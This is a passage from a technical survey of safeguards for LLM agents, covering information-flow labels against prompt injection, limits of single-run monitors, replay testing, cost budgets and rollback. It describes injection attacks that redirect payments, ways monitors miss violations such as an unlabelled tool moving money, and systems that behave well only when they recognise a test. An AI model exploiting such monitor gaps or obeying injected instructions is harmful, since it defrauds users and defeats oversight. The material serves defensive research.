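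| Randori without endorsement | not tested | not tested | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 41.5 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that, within the margin of error, Randori completes as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. But they tested only 16 tasks, so that margin is about 20 percentage points when there is no attack. The margins are smaller under attack, where CaMeL was almost 13 points ahead with MiMo. Randori could therefore still complete moderately fewer tasks than CaMeL without policy checks.

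Randori's large lead over CaMeL with policy checks also can't be attributed to the two languages alone, because Randori can endorse data and enforces only part of CaMeL's policy. For example, it requires a scheduled payment to have a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient.

Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and on the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's program endorsed what it read and paid the attacker. Without endorsement, the interpreter blocks this attack, but it also blocks the task when nobody has tampered with the file.

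Labels can't distinguish the two versions, because both consist of untrusted text that the user has told the agent to follow. Dongol proposes a criterion that separates such cases from other attacks by comparing the agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan and reads the same kind of data, but never obeys instructions in it. If an invoice contains an instruction to change the payee, the payment is acceptable, because the reference agent would make the same payment from an invoice that simply named that payee. If the invoice also asks for a second payment, the criterion rejects the run, because the reference agent would never make that payment. By this standard, the two successful attacks on Randori would probably be acceptable, since a file that simply named the attacker's account would have led to the same payment.

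The low number of successful attacks is weak evidence that the labels work. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or file access that the program for the user's task would not contain, so writing the program first is usually enough to stop it. CaMeL without policy checks also resisted attacks in all but 5 of its 622 completed runs. In two of those five, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, which recreated the kind of agent CaMeL was designed to replace. LLMbda's theorem is a stronger argument for it than the benchmark results, because the theorem also covers attacks that no benchmark includes.

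### Leaks and errors outside the theorem

Whether a run finishes can reveal about one bit. The theorem covers only what happens inside LLMbda, so an office that restarts failed runs from an ordinary script would recreate the leak in CaMeL's retry loop. LLMbda's evaluation rules also don't model time, so the theorem doesn't rule out timing leaks. Tallam and Miller mention a program that pauses for a secret number of seconds, which an observer could learn by timing the pause.

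The theorem also leaves out the company that runs the language model, an observer that receives the full text of every prompt. Willison notes that CaMeL can limit this exposure by running a smaller quarantined model on the user's own computer, because the privileged model receives only the user's request.

As in FIDES, the initial labels have to be correct, and a payment tool without an `assert` accepts any value. Garby and colleagues leave the tool developer to assign the labels and write the assertions.

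Their tools are also functions inside LLMbda that act on a record of the bank account. A real bank is outside the interpreter and doesn't preserve labels. The assistant might put a stranger's text into the description of a payment and later read it back from the list of transactions, which Randori treats as trusted. Messages between agents have the same problem. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), untrusted data can turn into instructions when one CaMeL agent passes it to another, even if each has its own interpreter. The paper's proposed extension keeps instructions and data in separate channels and preserves the labels between agents.

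As with FIDES, an action can comply with every label and still be a mistake. If the privileged model misreads the user's request and tries to pay invoice 141 instead of 114, the interpreter allows the payment.

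## Which rules cannot be checked by watching one run?

LLMbda's noninterference theorem compares two runs, but a monitor observes only one. This matters for Rule 2, which lets the proposed times depend on the free slots but not on the reasons for the busy ones. Suppose a colleague asks the office assistant for a meeting on Tuesday morning.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
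| Reason for the busy slot at 9 | team meeting | confidential interview |
| Time proposed | 10 | 11 |

Each run is acceptable on its own, since the assistant read a calendar it is allowed to read and proposed a free slot. Comparing the two runs shows that the proposed time depends on the reason for the busy slot. A model that picks slots at random could also produce this difference, so we assume for now that the assistant always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

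### Properties of sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such rules. Let T be the set of all traces a system can produce. An ordinary property P is a set of traces, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, which we can check one trace at a time. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, one for each system the policy permits, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. A limit on the average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow reply is acceptable depends on the other runs.

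A violation of a safety property can be seen in a finite beginning of one trace. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea to several traces. A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if every system that violates it can produce a set of at most k finite beginnings, and no compliant system could produce all of them. For example, suppose a system splits a password into k parts and is allowed to reveal some of them, but never all k across its runs. Showing a violation can take up to k runs, because each run might reveal only one part.

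Rule 2 is a 2-safety property. Runs A and B together prove a violation, and nothing the assistant does in other runs can undo it. The limit on average response time is not a k-safety property for any k, because enough quick replies in other runs can always bring the average back down.

### Why a single-run monitor finds nothing

The formula for Rule 2 is a special case of a purpose rule by Pandey and colleagues. For all runs t and t′:

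low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the task and any other unprotected input, hi(t) is the sensitive data the agent may read, and obs(t) is what it discloses. D extracts the part of the sensitive data that the agent is authorised to use for the purpose, in this case the free slots. α keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, which for Rule 2 are the proposed times. Pandey and colleagues also keep the recipient, the level of detail and any reason given.

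A monitor that checks each run separately and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. For any run t, there could be a system that produces only t. The formula then compares t only with itself, and α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t)), so the system complies and an alarm on t would be false. Since t could be any run, the monitor can never raise an alarm.

The proof does not depend on how the monitor decides, so it applies to a lookup table, a language model or a human reviewer. An assistant that always proposes the latest free slot complies with Rule 2 for every calendar and would also produce run B. The argument therefore does not require a system with only one run, which could seem artificial because a real assistant has to handle many calendars. More generally, Xu (2026) states in *The Oversight Gap* that for any trace, there is a compliant system and a violating system that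 could both have produced it.

### When one run is enough

Pandey and colleagues prove that checking the purpose rule requires comparing two runs if and only if two runs could agree on low and D(hi) but differ in α(obs). If no such pair exists, every system satisfies the rule.

Another rule can remove all such pairs. Suppose the office requires the assistant to propose the earliest free slot that fits the request. In any two runs that obey this rule and have the same request and free slots, the assistant must propose the same time, so the runs also satisfy Rule 2. A monitor can check the earliest-slot rule from a single run by comparing the proposal with the calendar. The assistant can no longer choose a more convenient slot, but for simple scheduling this may be the easiest solution.

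Otherwise, a single-run monitor cannot avoid false alarms. It could block every proposal once the assistant has read the reasons, as strict label tracking would, but this also stops assistants that comply. It could instead raise an alarm based on the proposed time. If compliant assistants propose eleven o'clock in 50% of runs and leaking ones in 70%, an alarm on every eleven o'clock proposal catches 70% of the leaking runs and clears 50% of the compliant ones, an average accuracy of 60%.

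No single-run monitor can do better in this example. Xu gives the limit as

average accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of compliant and violating runs, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Here it is 0.2.

Risking a false alarm is much more worthwhile when the assistant writes, "I have an interview at nine." An assistant that sends those words whatever the calendar contains would satisfy the formula, so flagging the message could be a false alarm, but no office would mind that mistake.

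Monitors don't always use the information that a single run contains. Xu tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on a simulated service that sometimes answered with another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak, but the models averaged 60.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For seven of the models, also asking whether the value was of the right kind raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same question didn't help when the leaked value looked just like a correct one.

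### Judges with one run and with two

Pandey and colleagues showed nine language models the individual actions from pairs of runs like A and B, using ten scenarios three times each. Eight models never blocked any of these actions. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, did so in 3 of 30 trials, about as often as it blocked harmless runs. All nine models blocked an obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider, in all 30 trials.

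When the same models saw both runs together, eight recognised the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick recognised it in 17. This shows that the judges had lacked information rather than ability. However, the study reports no false-alarm rate for harmless pairs, so it doesn't establish how reliable such a judge would be in practice.

Asking a model to imagine the other run doesn't supply the missing information. In Xu's tests, models that imagined a second run and compared it with the real one averaged 50.4% accuracy. Their imagined value matched the value from the real second run only 1.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65.8% when models had the real second run, and to 90.0% when they were also told to compare the two runs.

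Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six safeguards, including CaMeL and FIDES, and found that none compares one run with another. They judged the safeguards by their published designs, without running them. FIDES and another safeguard, SAFEFLOW, covered seven of the study's eight types of failure. Every safeguard missed the eighth, the purpose violation.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a defence outside the survey, runs the model a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request, but keeps the tool results the agent has already received. If the model still makes a similar tool call, the call probably came from an instruction planted in those results. Combined with a prompt-based defence, this reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o to 0.32% in AgentDojo, while the agent completed 68.72% of its tasks under attack. A check of Rule 2 would have to change the private reason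 instead of the task, and look for a suspicious difference between the runs rather than a similarity.

Some failures that build up over several actions can be detected from one run. In another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, an agent based on Qwen3-30B could share calendar information up to a limit that the user had agreed to. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but in 22 of 60 runs the total exceeded the limit. A guard that compared each action with the agent's task left 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total left none, and it blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent based on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit. A monitor can detect this consent failure from one run by adding up the disclosures, but no total computed from run B can show what the assistant would have proposed after a team meeting.

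### How code makes the comparison provable

For ordinary programs, we can turn a rule about two runs into a rule about one run of a larger program. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, describe this method. Here is a program that behaves like the assistant in runs A and B, followed by a copy of itself with new variable names:

```
if reason = "interview" then time := 11 else time := 10
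if reason' = "interview" then time' := 11 else time' := 10
```

Rule 2 now requires that if the two copies start with the same request and the same free slots, then time = time′ at the end. This is an ordinary property of the doubled program, so the usual proof methods apply. The property fails here when only one of the two reasons is "interview". Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same reduction works for every k-safety rule, with k copies of the system. Pandey and colleagues used two copies and a constraint solver to find their violating pair.

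Now let a language model choose the time:

```
time := model(request, free, reason)
time' := model(request', free', reason')
```

In the oracle model, the proof fails because the two prompts differ in the reason. If the developer leaves the reason out of the prompts, the proof succeeds because the same oracle receives the same prompt twice.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) contains a proof of this kind. Each agent sees only the part of the data that its role permits. If two states of the data agree on that part and the language model's outputs are the same, the agent acts identically in both.

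The code around the model may not reveal whether a secret reaches the prompt. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on whose code always calls `send_email(body)`, while instructions in ordinary language specify what the model writes. The instructions call for a fixed template in one version and a password from the prompt in another. Both versions have the same code, so no proof based on that code alone can accept one and reject the other.

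HyperLTL gives such comparisons a standard notation. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, add variables for whole traces to LTL. Rule 2 then becomes

∀π ∀π′ (G(request_π = request_π′ ∧ free_π = free_π′) → G(times_π = times_π′))

where π and π′ range over all traces of the system. Clarkson and colleagues give a similar formula for a login program that may reveal whether a password is correct but nothing else about it.

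A model checker for HyperLTL needs a complete transition system, including how the language model and its environment respond. The formula compares the two traces position by position. If the assistant reads one extra email in run B, the proposals appear at different steps, and the check reports a difference even if the proposed times match. A developer can instead compare the proposals in order and ignore the steps between them, but the check will then miss anything the delay itself might reveal.

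### Running two copies to prevent the leak

*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) prevents leaks instead of detecting them, by running a program once for each security level. The public copy receives default values in place of secrets, and only this copy may produce public output. The secret copy receives the real values and may produce only secret output. A public message can't depend on a secret, whatever the program does, because the copy that produces it never receives the secret. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that precise detection of noninterference violations is impossible, so methods of this kind avoid false alarms by changing the program's behaviour.

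For the office assistant, the public copy would read the free slots and write to colleagues, while the secret copy would read the whole calendar and write only to the user. The developer doesn't need to understand the model to do this, so it suits agents better than self-composition or HyperLTL. If the assistant has nothing private to tell the user, the developer can run just the public copy.

Running two copies can repeat the side effects of tool calls. If both copies ask the user to confirm a meeting, the user gets the same question twice. Devriese and Piessens avoid this by making the secret copy wait for the public copy and reuse the answer it receives. They prove that if a program finishes and leaks nothing, even through whether it finishes, adding the extra copy does not change its results.

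This arrangement fits an agent less well, because its two copies may choose different tools. If the secret copy needs the result of a call that the public copy never makes, it waits forever. If the model samples its answers, the copies might differ even with identical data. For example, the public copy might propose ten o'clock while the secret copy reports to the user that it proposed eleven. Devriese and Piessens see no fundamental obstacle to handling nondeterministic programs, but they prove their theorems only for a deterministic language.

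In tests on browser programs, running the copies one after the other usually at least doubled the running time. On a computer with two processor cores, running them in parallel typically added 2 to 25% to the time but increased memory use by 50 to 100%. For an agent that pays for each token, running the copies in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the token bill.

### From equal answers to equal distributions

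Most agents choose some of their words at random, so we now drop the assumption that the same prompt always gets the same answer. As in the theorem for LLMbda, we then have to compare probabilities. For every possible proposal x and any two reasons r and r′:

P(x | request, free, r) = P(x | request, free, r′)

A finite number of runs can't prove that this equation fails. Xu proves this by showing that if the assistant could propose ten or eleven whatever the reason, a compliant assistant could also have produced any finite list of results, however unlikely. More runs make the evidence stronger but never conclusive.

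Suppose a compliant assistant proposes eleven in 50% of runs, and we want to detect an increase to 55% when the reason is an interview. We make n runs with each reason and report a leak if the observed rates differ by more than 2.5 percentage points in that direction. The difference between the rates has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). To keep the risks of a false alarm and of a missed leak at 5% each, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard errors from both 0 and 5 points:

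1.645 × √(0.5/n) = 0.025, so n ≈ 2,200

This means about 2,200 runs per reason, or 4,400 in total. If we don't know in advance which way the leak would shift the rate, we need about 2,600 per reason. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the difference in rates, as Xu proves in general. Detecting an increase from 50% to 60% takes about 540 runs per reason, while detecting one from 50% to 51% takes about 54,000.

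These numbers cover one request, one calendar and one pair of reasons. An office that tests 20 such combinations at the same threshold should expect about one false alarm even if the assistant complies. A stricter threshold reduces the risk of false alarms but requires even more runs.

Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling episodes, found no leak, and put the leak rate per episode below 3.7% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence against a frequent, obvious leak, but 80 episodes are far too few to detect a five-percentage-point shift in how often the agent proposes a particular slot.

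Their first analysis reported a significant leak. When they read the outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same slots for both reasons and that their software had mistaken a difference in wording for a leak. A larger sample would only have made the false result look more convincing.

### When replay is affordable

To check Rule 2, an office has to replay a run with a different reason and compare the two runs. Comparing runs that happen anyway could save money, and *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) describes monitors that store earlier traces and compare each new one with them. For some rules, a single stored trace is enough as a reference. But Rule 2 applies only to runs with the same request and the same free slots, and such a pair will seldom occur by chance because a working week of 40 one-hour slots has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns of free and busy time, about a trillion.

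Replaying a run requires a resettable environment. In Clarkson and Schneider's theory, an observer may restart the system at any time. For the office assistant, this requires a sandbox with copies of the calendar and mailbox, and a mail tool that records messages without sending them. At 20 cents a run, 4,400 runs cost 880 dollars. That may be reasonable once before deploying a new version, but not before every proposal.

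Replaying only the last model call, with the earlier tool results unchanged, could reduce the cost to 44 dollars at one cent per call. This would test whether the reason affects the final choice of time, but would miss any effect on earlier steps, such as which emails the assistant opens.

Large leaks take far fewer replays to find. In Xu's simulated service, a leaking system always gave another customer's value, which each replay drew afresh from four possible values. The leak stayed hidden only if all k replays drew the same value, which has probability 4^(1−k), or 1 in 4 for two replays and 1 in 64 for four. Models that compared only the requested value were 88.4% accurate with two replays and 99.3% with four, even though the wording changed from run to run.

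Someone must still choose which parts of the reply to compare. When Xu added leaks elsewhere in the reply, models that compared only the requested value missed 98.6% of them. Models told to look for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks but also flagged 75.7% of the harmless replies. For Rule 2, comparing only the proposed times avoids most false alarms, but it misses leaks in the wording, such as a warmer apology whenever the user has an interview.

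Xu also notes that a system that recognises a test can behave well only during the test, so passing the replays doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in real use. The sandbox should therefore look as much like the real office as possible, which is harder when other people take part. An engineer can restore the calendar and mailbox from a backup, but can't make a colleague forget a proposal they have already read. Replaying a negotiation over several emails requires a simulated colleague, whose replies may differ from a real one's.

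## Can an agent's cost and running time be bounded in advance?

Rule 3, the five-dollar limit, doesn't require a comparison between runs, but people easily confuse it with a stronger promise:

- The run stops before its cost exceeds five dollars.
- The assistant finishes the task for at most five dollars.

A harness can guarantee that a run stops, whatever the model does, by keeping a count and ending the run at a set limit. Whether the assistant finishes the task depends on how the model works through it, and the oracle model makes no assumptions about that.

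For conventional code, a proof that bounds resource use usually also shows that the program finishes its work. Ranking functions and amortised analysis bound the resources a program uses when it runs until it ends on its own. If a sorting program ends after at most n² comparisons and its output is then sorted, the user will get a sorted list within that many comparisons. For an agent, the bound guarantees only that it will stop, not that it will have completed its task.

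Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, measured how often an agent finishes its task when a token limit can stop it first. An agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B tried to repair 136 short Python programs, four times each. With only a high safety limit of 40,000 tokens, it succeeded in 73.5% of runs. With an enforced limit of 1,532 tokens, it succeeded in 53.5%, and the harness ended 253 of the 544 runs at the limit. However, the agent used about a twelfth as many tokens per repaired program under the lower limit.

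### A limit on rounds

The formal language *λ_A* represents an agent's loop as fix_n e, where e is the body of the loop and n is the maximum number of rounds. When n is 0, the loop returns its input unchanged. Otherwise it runs the body once, and the body can continue by calling a copy of the loop with the limit n − 1. The loop provably ends after at most n rounds if every model call and tool call returns.

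The proof also assumes that the body uses its copy of the loop at most once, which the typing rules don't enforce. A body that splits a job in two and runs the loop on each half has a valid type, and it can take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 rounds, or 1,048,575 for n = 20. A harness that lets agents start sub-agents therefore needs one count for the whole tree of agents rather than one per branch.

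The cost theorem limits an agent's total cost to n times the price of the most expensive call, which assumes one charged call per round. But the theorem counts both model calls and tool calls, and a normal round contains one of each. If a model call and a web search each cost one cent, a round costs two cents, but the theorem allows only one. The paper's test of the bound in effect corrects this by allowing two calls per round, which gives a limit of 40 calls for a 20-round research agent. The agent made 15 calls. The paper's list of results checked with the proof assistant Coq includes the bound on rounds but not the bound on cost.

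The repair is simple. If a round makes at most one model call and one tool call, then

cost ≤ n × (highest price of a model call + highest price of a tool call)

A harness that automatically repeats failed calls has to count the repeats as well.

Running time has a bound of the same form. If the harness waits at most 60 seconds for the model and 30 seconds for a tool in each round, 20 rounds take at most 30 minutes, plus the harness's own processing time. Time is easier to limit than money because the harness has its own clock and can stop waiting in the middle of a call. However, a bank can still carry out a payment request it has already received after the harness stops waiting.

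Some agent configurations guarantee that the agent will stop by limiting its number of rounds, but define no action for ending its work. The checker based on λ_A found 95 of these among 835 configurations from GitHub. Another 88 had no visible way to stop. The checker read only configuration files, so some of these agents may stop because of code elsewhere.

### A history that grows

The repaired bound still needs a highest price for a model call. That price rises during a run because the harness sends the history again with every call. Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens, and each round adds 1,500 tokens of model output and tool results. The total input for 20 calls is

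20 × 2,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 40,000 + 285,000 = 325,000 tokens

Multiplying the first prompt's length by 20 calls gives an estimate of 40,000 tokens, or 12 cents at three dollars per million input tokens. The actual bill is 98 cents. Doubling the number of calls to 40 raises the total to 1,250,000 tokens, almost four times the total for 20 calls.

We can still bound the total by multiplying the 20 calls by the largest prompt, here 30,500 tokens. This gives 610,000 tokens, nearly twice the true total. In practice nobody knows the growth rate beforehand, since one tool result may be a sentence and the next a long contract. The harness therefore has to limit the prompt's length, for example by cutting tool results or summarising old messages. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, the bound for 20 calls is two million tokens.

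Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) counts cached input at a tenth of the normal rate. At that rate, the 325,000 tokens would cost as much as about 60,000 new ones. But the harness can't guarantee that the text is still in the provider's cache, so a worst-case bound has to use the full price.

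Past runs don't provide a bound either. Nabi and colleagues cite measurements in which one run used up to thirty times as many tokens as another run of the same task.

### Reserving money before a call

Blockchains such as Ethereum also charge for computation, but they can calculate the price of each instruction before executing it. With a language model, the provider counts the tokens, and nobody knows how long the answer will be until the model has written it. A harness that checks its balance only after each call can therefore exceed its budget by up to the cost of one call. If the limit is $5, the assistant has spent $4.90 and the next call costs 15 cents, the harness stops the assistant only after it has spent $5.05.

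To prevent this, the harness can reserve an upper estimate r before the call. It makes the call only if

money spent + other outstanding reservations + r ≤ 5

After each call, it replaces the reservation r with the actual charge c and releases the difference. If c ≤ r for every call, the total never exceeds five dollars.

Suppose an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget. Its next prompt has 30,500 tokens and the answer may have up to 4,000, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The harness has to reserve 9.15 cents for the prompt and 6 cents for the answer. That is more than the remaining 10 cents, so it refuses the call. If the answer had turned out to be 500 tokens long, the call would have cost 9.9 cents and stayed within the budget.

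*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents a software library that makes such reservations. By default it reserves four to six times the actual cost. An estimator that adapts to earlier calls reduces the median reservation to about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the input tokens makes the estimate nearly exact but adds roughly one to two seconds per call. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a limit of five cents, the default version ran 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents.

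The guarantee depends on conditions outside the library. The estimate must cover every input token the provider bills, the provider must respect the output limit and report its charges truthfully, and prices must stay the same during the run. Reasoning models break the condition on output because they write hidden tokens before the visible answer, often 5 to 50 times as many as the answer contains. The provider bills for these tokens, but the ordinary output limit doesn't cover them. Khan excludes these models from the guarantee and recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control. This is a large exception, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all offer such models.

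Khan also simulated a provider that reports only half of its charges. The true cost exceeded the limit in 666 of 1,000 sessions. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded the limit, by 138% on average. Comparing the library's records with the real bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over the limit to 593 and the average excess to 23%. Such comparisons reduce overspending but can't prevent it.

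### Overruns and shared budgets

Khan's study also documents 63 confirmed cost overruns in 21 open-source projects. Each project had at least 1,000 GitHub stars and either offered some control over cost or had a reported issue about overspending. Khan searched their issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of those 110, 63 were the confirmed overruns and the other 47 were mostly missing features. The largest loss was about $2,150, reported by a single user.

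This shows that overruns recur in independently written software, but not how common they are, because Khan looked where they were likely to appear. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without the cost-related terms, 12 had similar reports, though only one person classified those reports.

Of the 110 entries in the main catalogue, 27 concern agents that keep retrying and 11 concern work divided among several agents. Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if their costs are added correctly. For example, three agents may each check the budget, find enough money and start a call before any of them has recorded its spending.

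Khan reproduced this with three simultaneous calls that each cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each agent estimated its call at 31 units.

| Budget control | Limit | Calls made | Spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
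| Budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. After the first reservation, 29 units remain, so the harness refuses the other two calls. With an equal split, each agent gets 20 units, which is too few for even one call, so spending stays within the limit but no work gets done. The model settings made repeated runs almost identical, so the 30 repetitions show that the fault can occur but are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

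The split versions use *ownership types* in the programming language Rust. A budget is a value with exactly one owner, and spending from it uses up the old value and returns a new one:

```
let (rest, receipt) = budget.spend(31)?;
budget.spend(31)?;   // compile error: budget no longer exists
```

The compiler rejects a program that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after dividing it. The types prevent a programmer from accidentally bypassing the subtraction that happens while the program runs, but they don't prove the spending limit, which still depends on that subtraction and on estimates. Khan found that a four-line Python counter worked just as well for a single agent. Most of the projects in the catalogue use Python, and rewriting an agent in Rust for this purpose seems worthwhile only if many agents share a budget.

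### Dividing a budget among agents

Sub-agents may start sub-agents of their own, so a limit has to hold at every level. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, call the necessary rule *conservation*: the budgets that an agent hands out may not add up to more than its own budget. They also suggest holding back 10 to 15% for coordination and surprises. The office assistant's five dollars could be divided like this, in cents:

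```
assistant                     500
├─ reserve                     50
├─ mail agent                 150
│  ├─ its own calls            20
│  ├─ invoice reader           80
│  └─ meeting-request reader   50
├─ calendar agent             100
└─ payment agent              200
```

If every agent stays within its share, the whole tree stays within 500. Unspent money returns to the reserve. When the mail agent and its two readers finish after spending 90 cents, the reserve rises from 50 to 110, and the assistant can give the calendar agent another 40. Two agents that work side by side for ten minutes take ten minutes altogether, so they don't have to divide time as they divide money. Each only has to meet its parent's deadline.

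Ye and Tan found no violation of conservation in 50 research tasks with three agents each. Conservation applies to the budgets handed out, not to spending, and one agent still used 56,000 tokens from a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor checked consumption after each action, so it could stop further calls but couldn't keep a large one within the limit. Adding reservations prevents such overruns under Khan's conditions.

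Another experiment used 70 programming problems and a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it. The first version was limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and the second to six rounds with no token limit.

| | No token limit | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Most of the savings probably came from the limit of three rounds and the prompts about the budget rather than from the token limit, since the average run with limits used only 7% of its token allowance.

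### Do models know what a task will cost?

A model that could predict the resources it needs might make runs more likely to finish, because it could choose a less demanding approach or decline a task early. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, question answering with a search tool, software repair and running a warehouse. The researchers recorded complete runs, replayed each one up to each step, and asked the model at that point how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

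In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models' incorrect cost ranges were more often too low than too high. For successful software repairs, between 6.5% and 44.3% of the ranges contained the true remaining cost, depending on the model. In runs that eventually failed, the models still classified the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

On the puzzle, training raised how often a 7-billion-parameter model's ranges contained the true cost from 10.5% to 47%. The same method reached 78.5% for warehouse costs. But models trained on one task kept only 17 to 36% of their score when tested on another.

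Such predictions can still save money. When Lin and colleagues stopped each run as soon as the model predicted that the task was impossible, they saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Stopping early is a sensible way to reduce waste, but a harness can't safely use the model's estimate to decide how much budget to reserve.

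Telling a model its limit may not help either. Nabi and colleagues added a sentence about the enforced budget to some prompts and an unrelated sentence of similar length to others. The agent repaired 57.9% of the programs with the budget sentence, 60.7% with the unrelated one and 53.5% with no extra sentence. Without the unrelated sentence as a control, the budget information would have appeared to help. Showing the remaining budget after every turn made no useful difference. The study used two fairly small models, and larger ones may respond differently.

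### What a hard stop leaves behind

Suppose the assistant pays invoice 114 and reaches its limit before recording the payment. On the next run, it finds the invoice marked unpaid and may pay it again, which Rule 1 as written allows.

A database avoids such half-finished work by restoring the original values when a transaction fails. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) explains that this is possible because the database owns all the data involved. An agent that uses outside services has to rely on *compensation*, a separate action, such as requesting a refund, that reverses the effect of an earlier one. Compensation is weaker because other people can see the original effect until the compensation runs, some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be compensated, and the result may differ from the original state.

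It may be unclear what the harness has to reverse. If the connection fails during a payment, the bank may or may not have carried it out. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened, and that compensation needs its own permissions and can fail. Repeating the step is also risky. According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), an agent restored to an earlier point may write a slightly different request, which the receiving service may treat as a new one.

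Some systems let a language model write or choose the compensations. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises one of them, SagaLLM, because the model's mistakes can then also affect recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found support for any kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions.

Rollback also costs money, so a harness that spends its whole budget on the task can't roll back. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a simple version of this problem by treating the final answer as one of the actions the budget must cover. Its controller compares the value of searching again with the value of answering now.

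For the office assistant, the harness could set aside a closing budget. Let K(s) be the highest cost of closing the task properly from state s. The harness then allows an action with reservation r only if, for every state s′ that the action could lead to,

money spent + r + K(s′) ≤ 5

If the five-dollar budget covers K at the start, this test ensures that the harness can always afford to close. Suppose the final report costs up to 10 cents and recording each payment costs up to 2 cents. With two unrecorded payments, K is 14 cents, so the harness reserves that amount. Before allowing a third payment, it must set aside the cost of the payment call and another 2 cents to record it.

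This guarantees more than a hard stop does, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the task. It works only if ordinary code carries out the closing steps at a known maximum cost and the tools those steps use are available. If a model decides how to close, the harness can limit the spending but can't guarantee an orderly result.

In some situations, there is no orderly outcome for code to choose. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* describes a user who has paid a deposit when the system correctly stops the rest of the application. The user loses the deposit and receives only an error message. The paper argues that an irreversible step like this calls for a decision rather than a rollback. The closing budget should therefore cover a message to the user, sent while there is still time to decide, that states what the assistant has done, what remains open and how much more money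 it needs to continue.

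## What happens when tools are added or written during the run?

The closing budget works only if the harness has a description of what each tool does and costs, and most of the other checks need similar information. Suppose that halfway through a run the office assistant gains a tool named `sync_notes`, which takes no arguments. It copies the user's notes, including one about the confidential interview, to an online notebook that colleagues can read. It also brings back the colleagues' changes and pays every invoice that a note lists as due. None of the office's rules mentions `sync_notes`.

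The monitor for Rule 1 responds only to events labelled *approve* or *pay*. Its labelling function gives a call to `sync_notes` neither label, so the automaton stays in *waiting* even though the call moves money out of the account. The formula ¬pay(i) W approve(i) is true of the recorded trace because the trace contains no event labelled *pay*.

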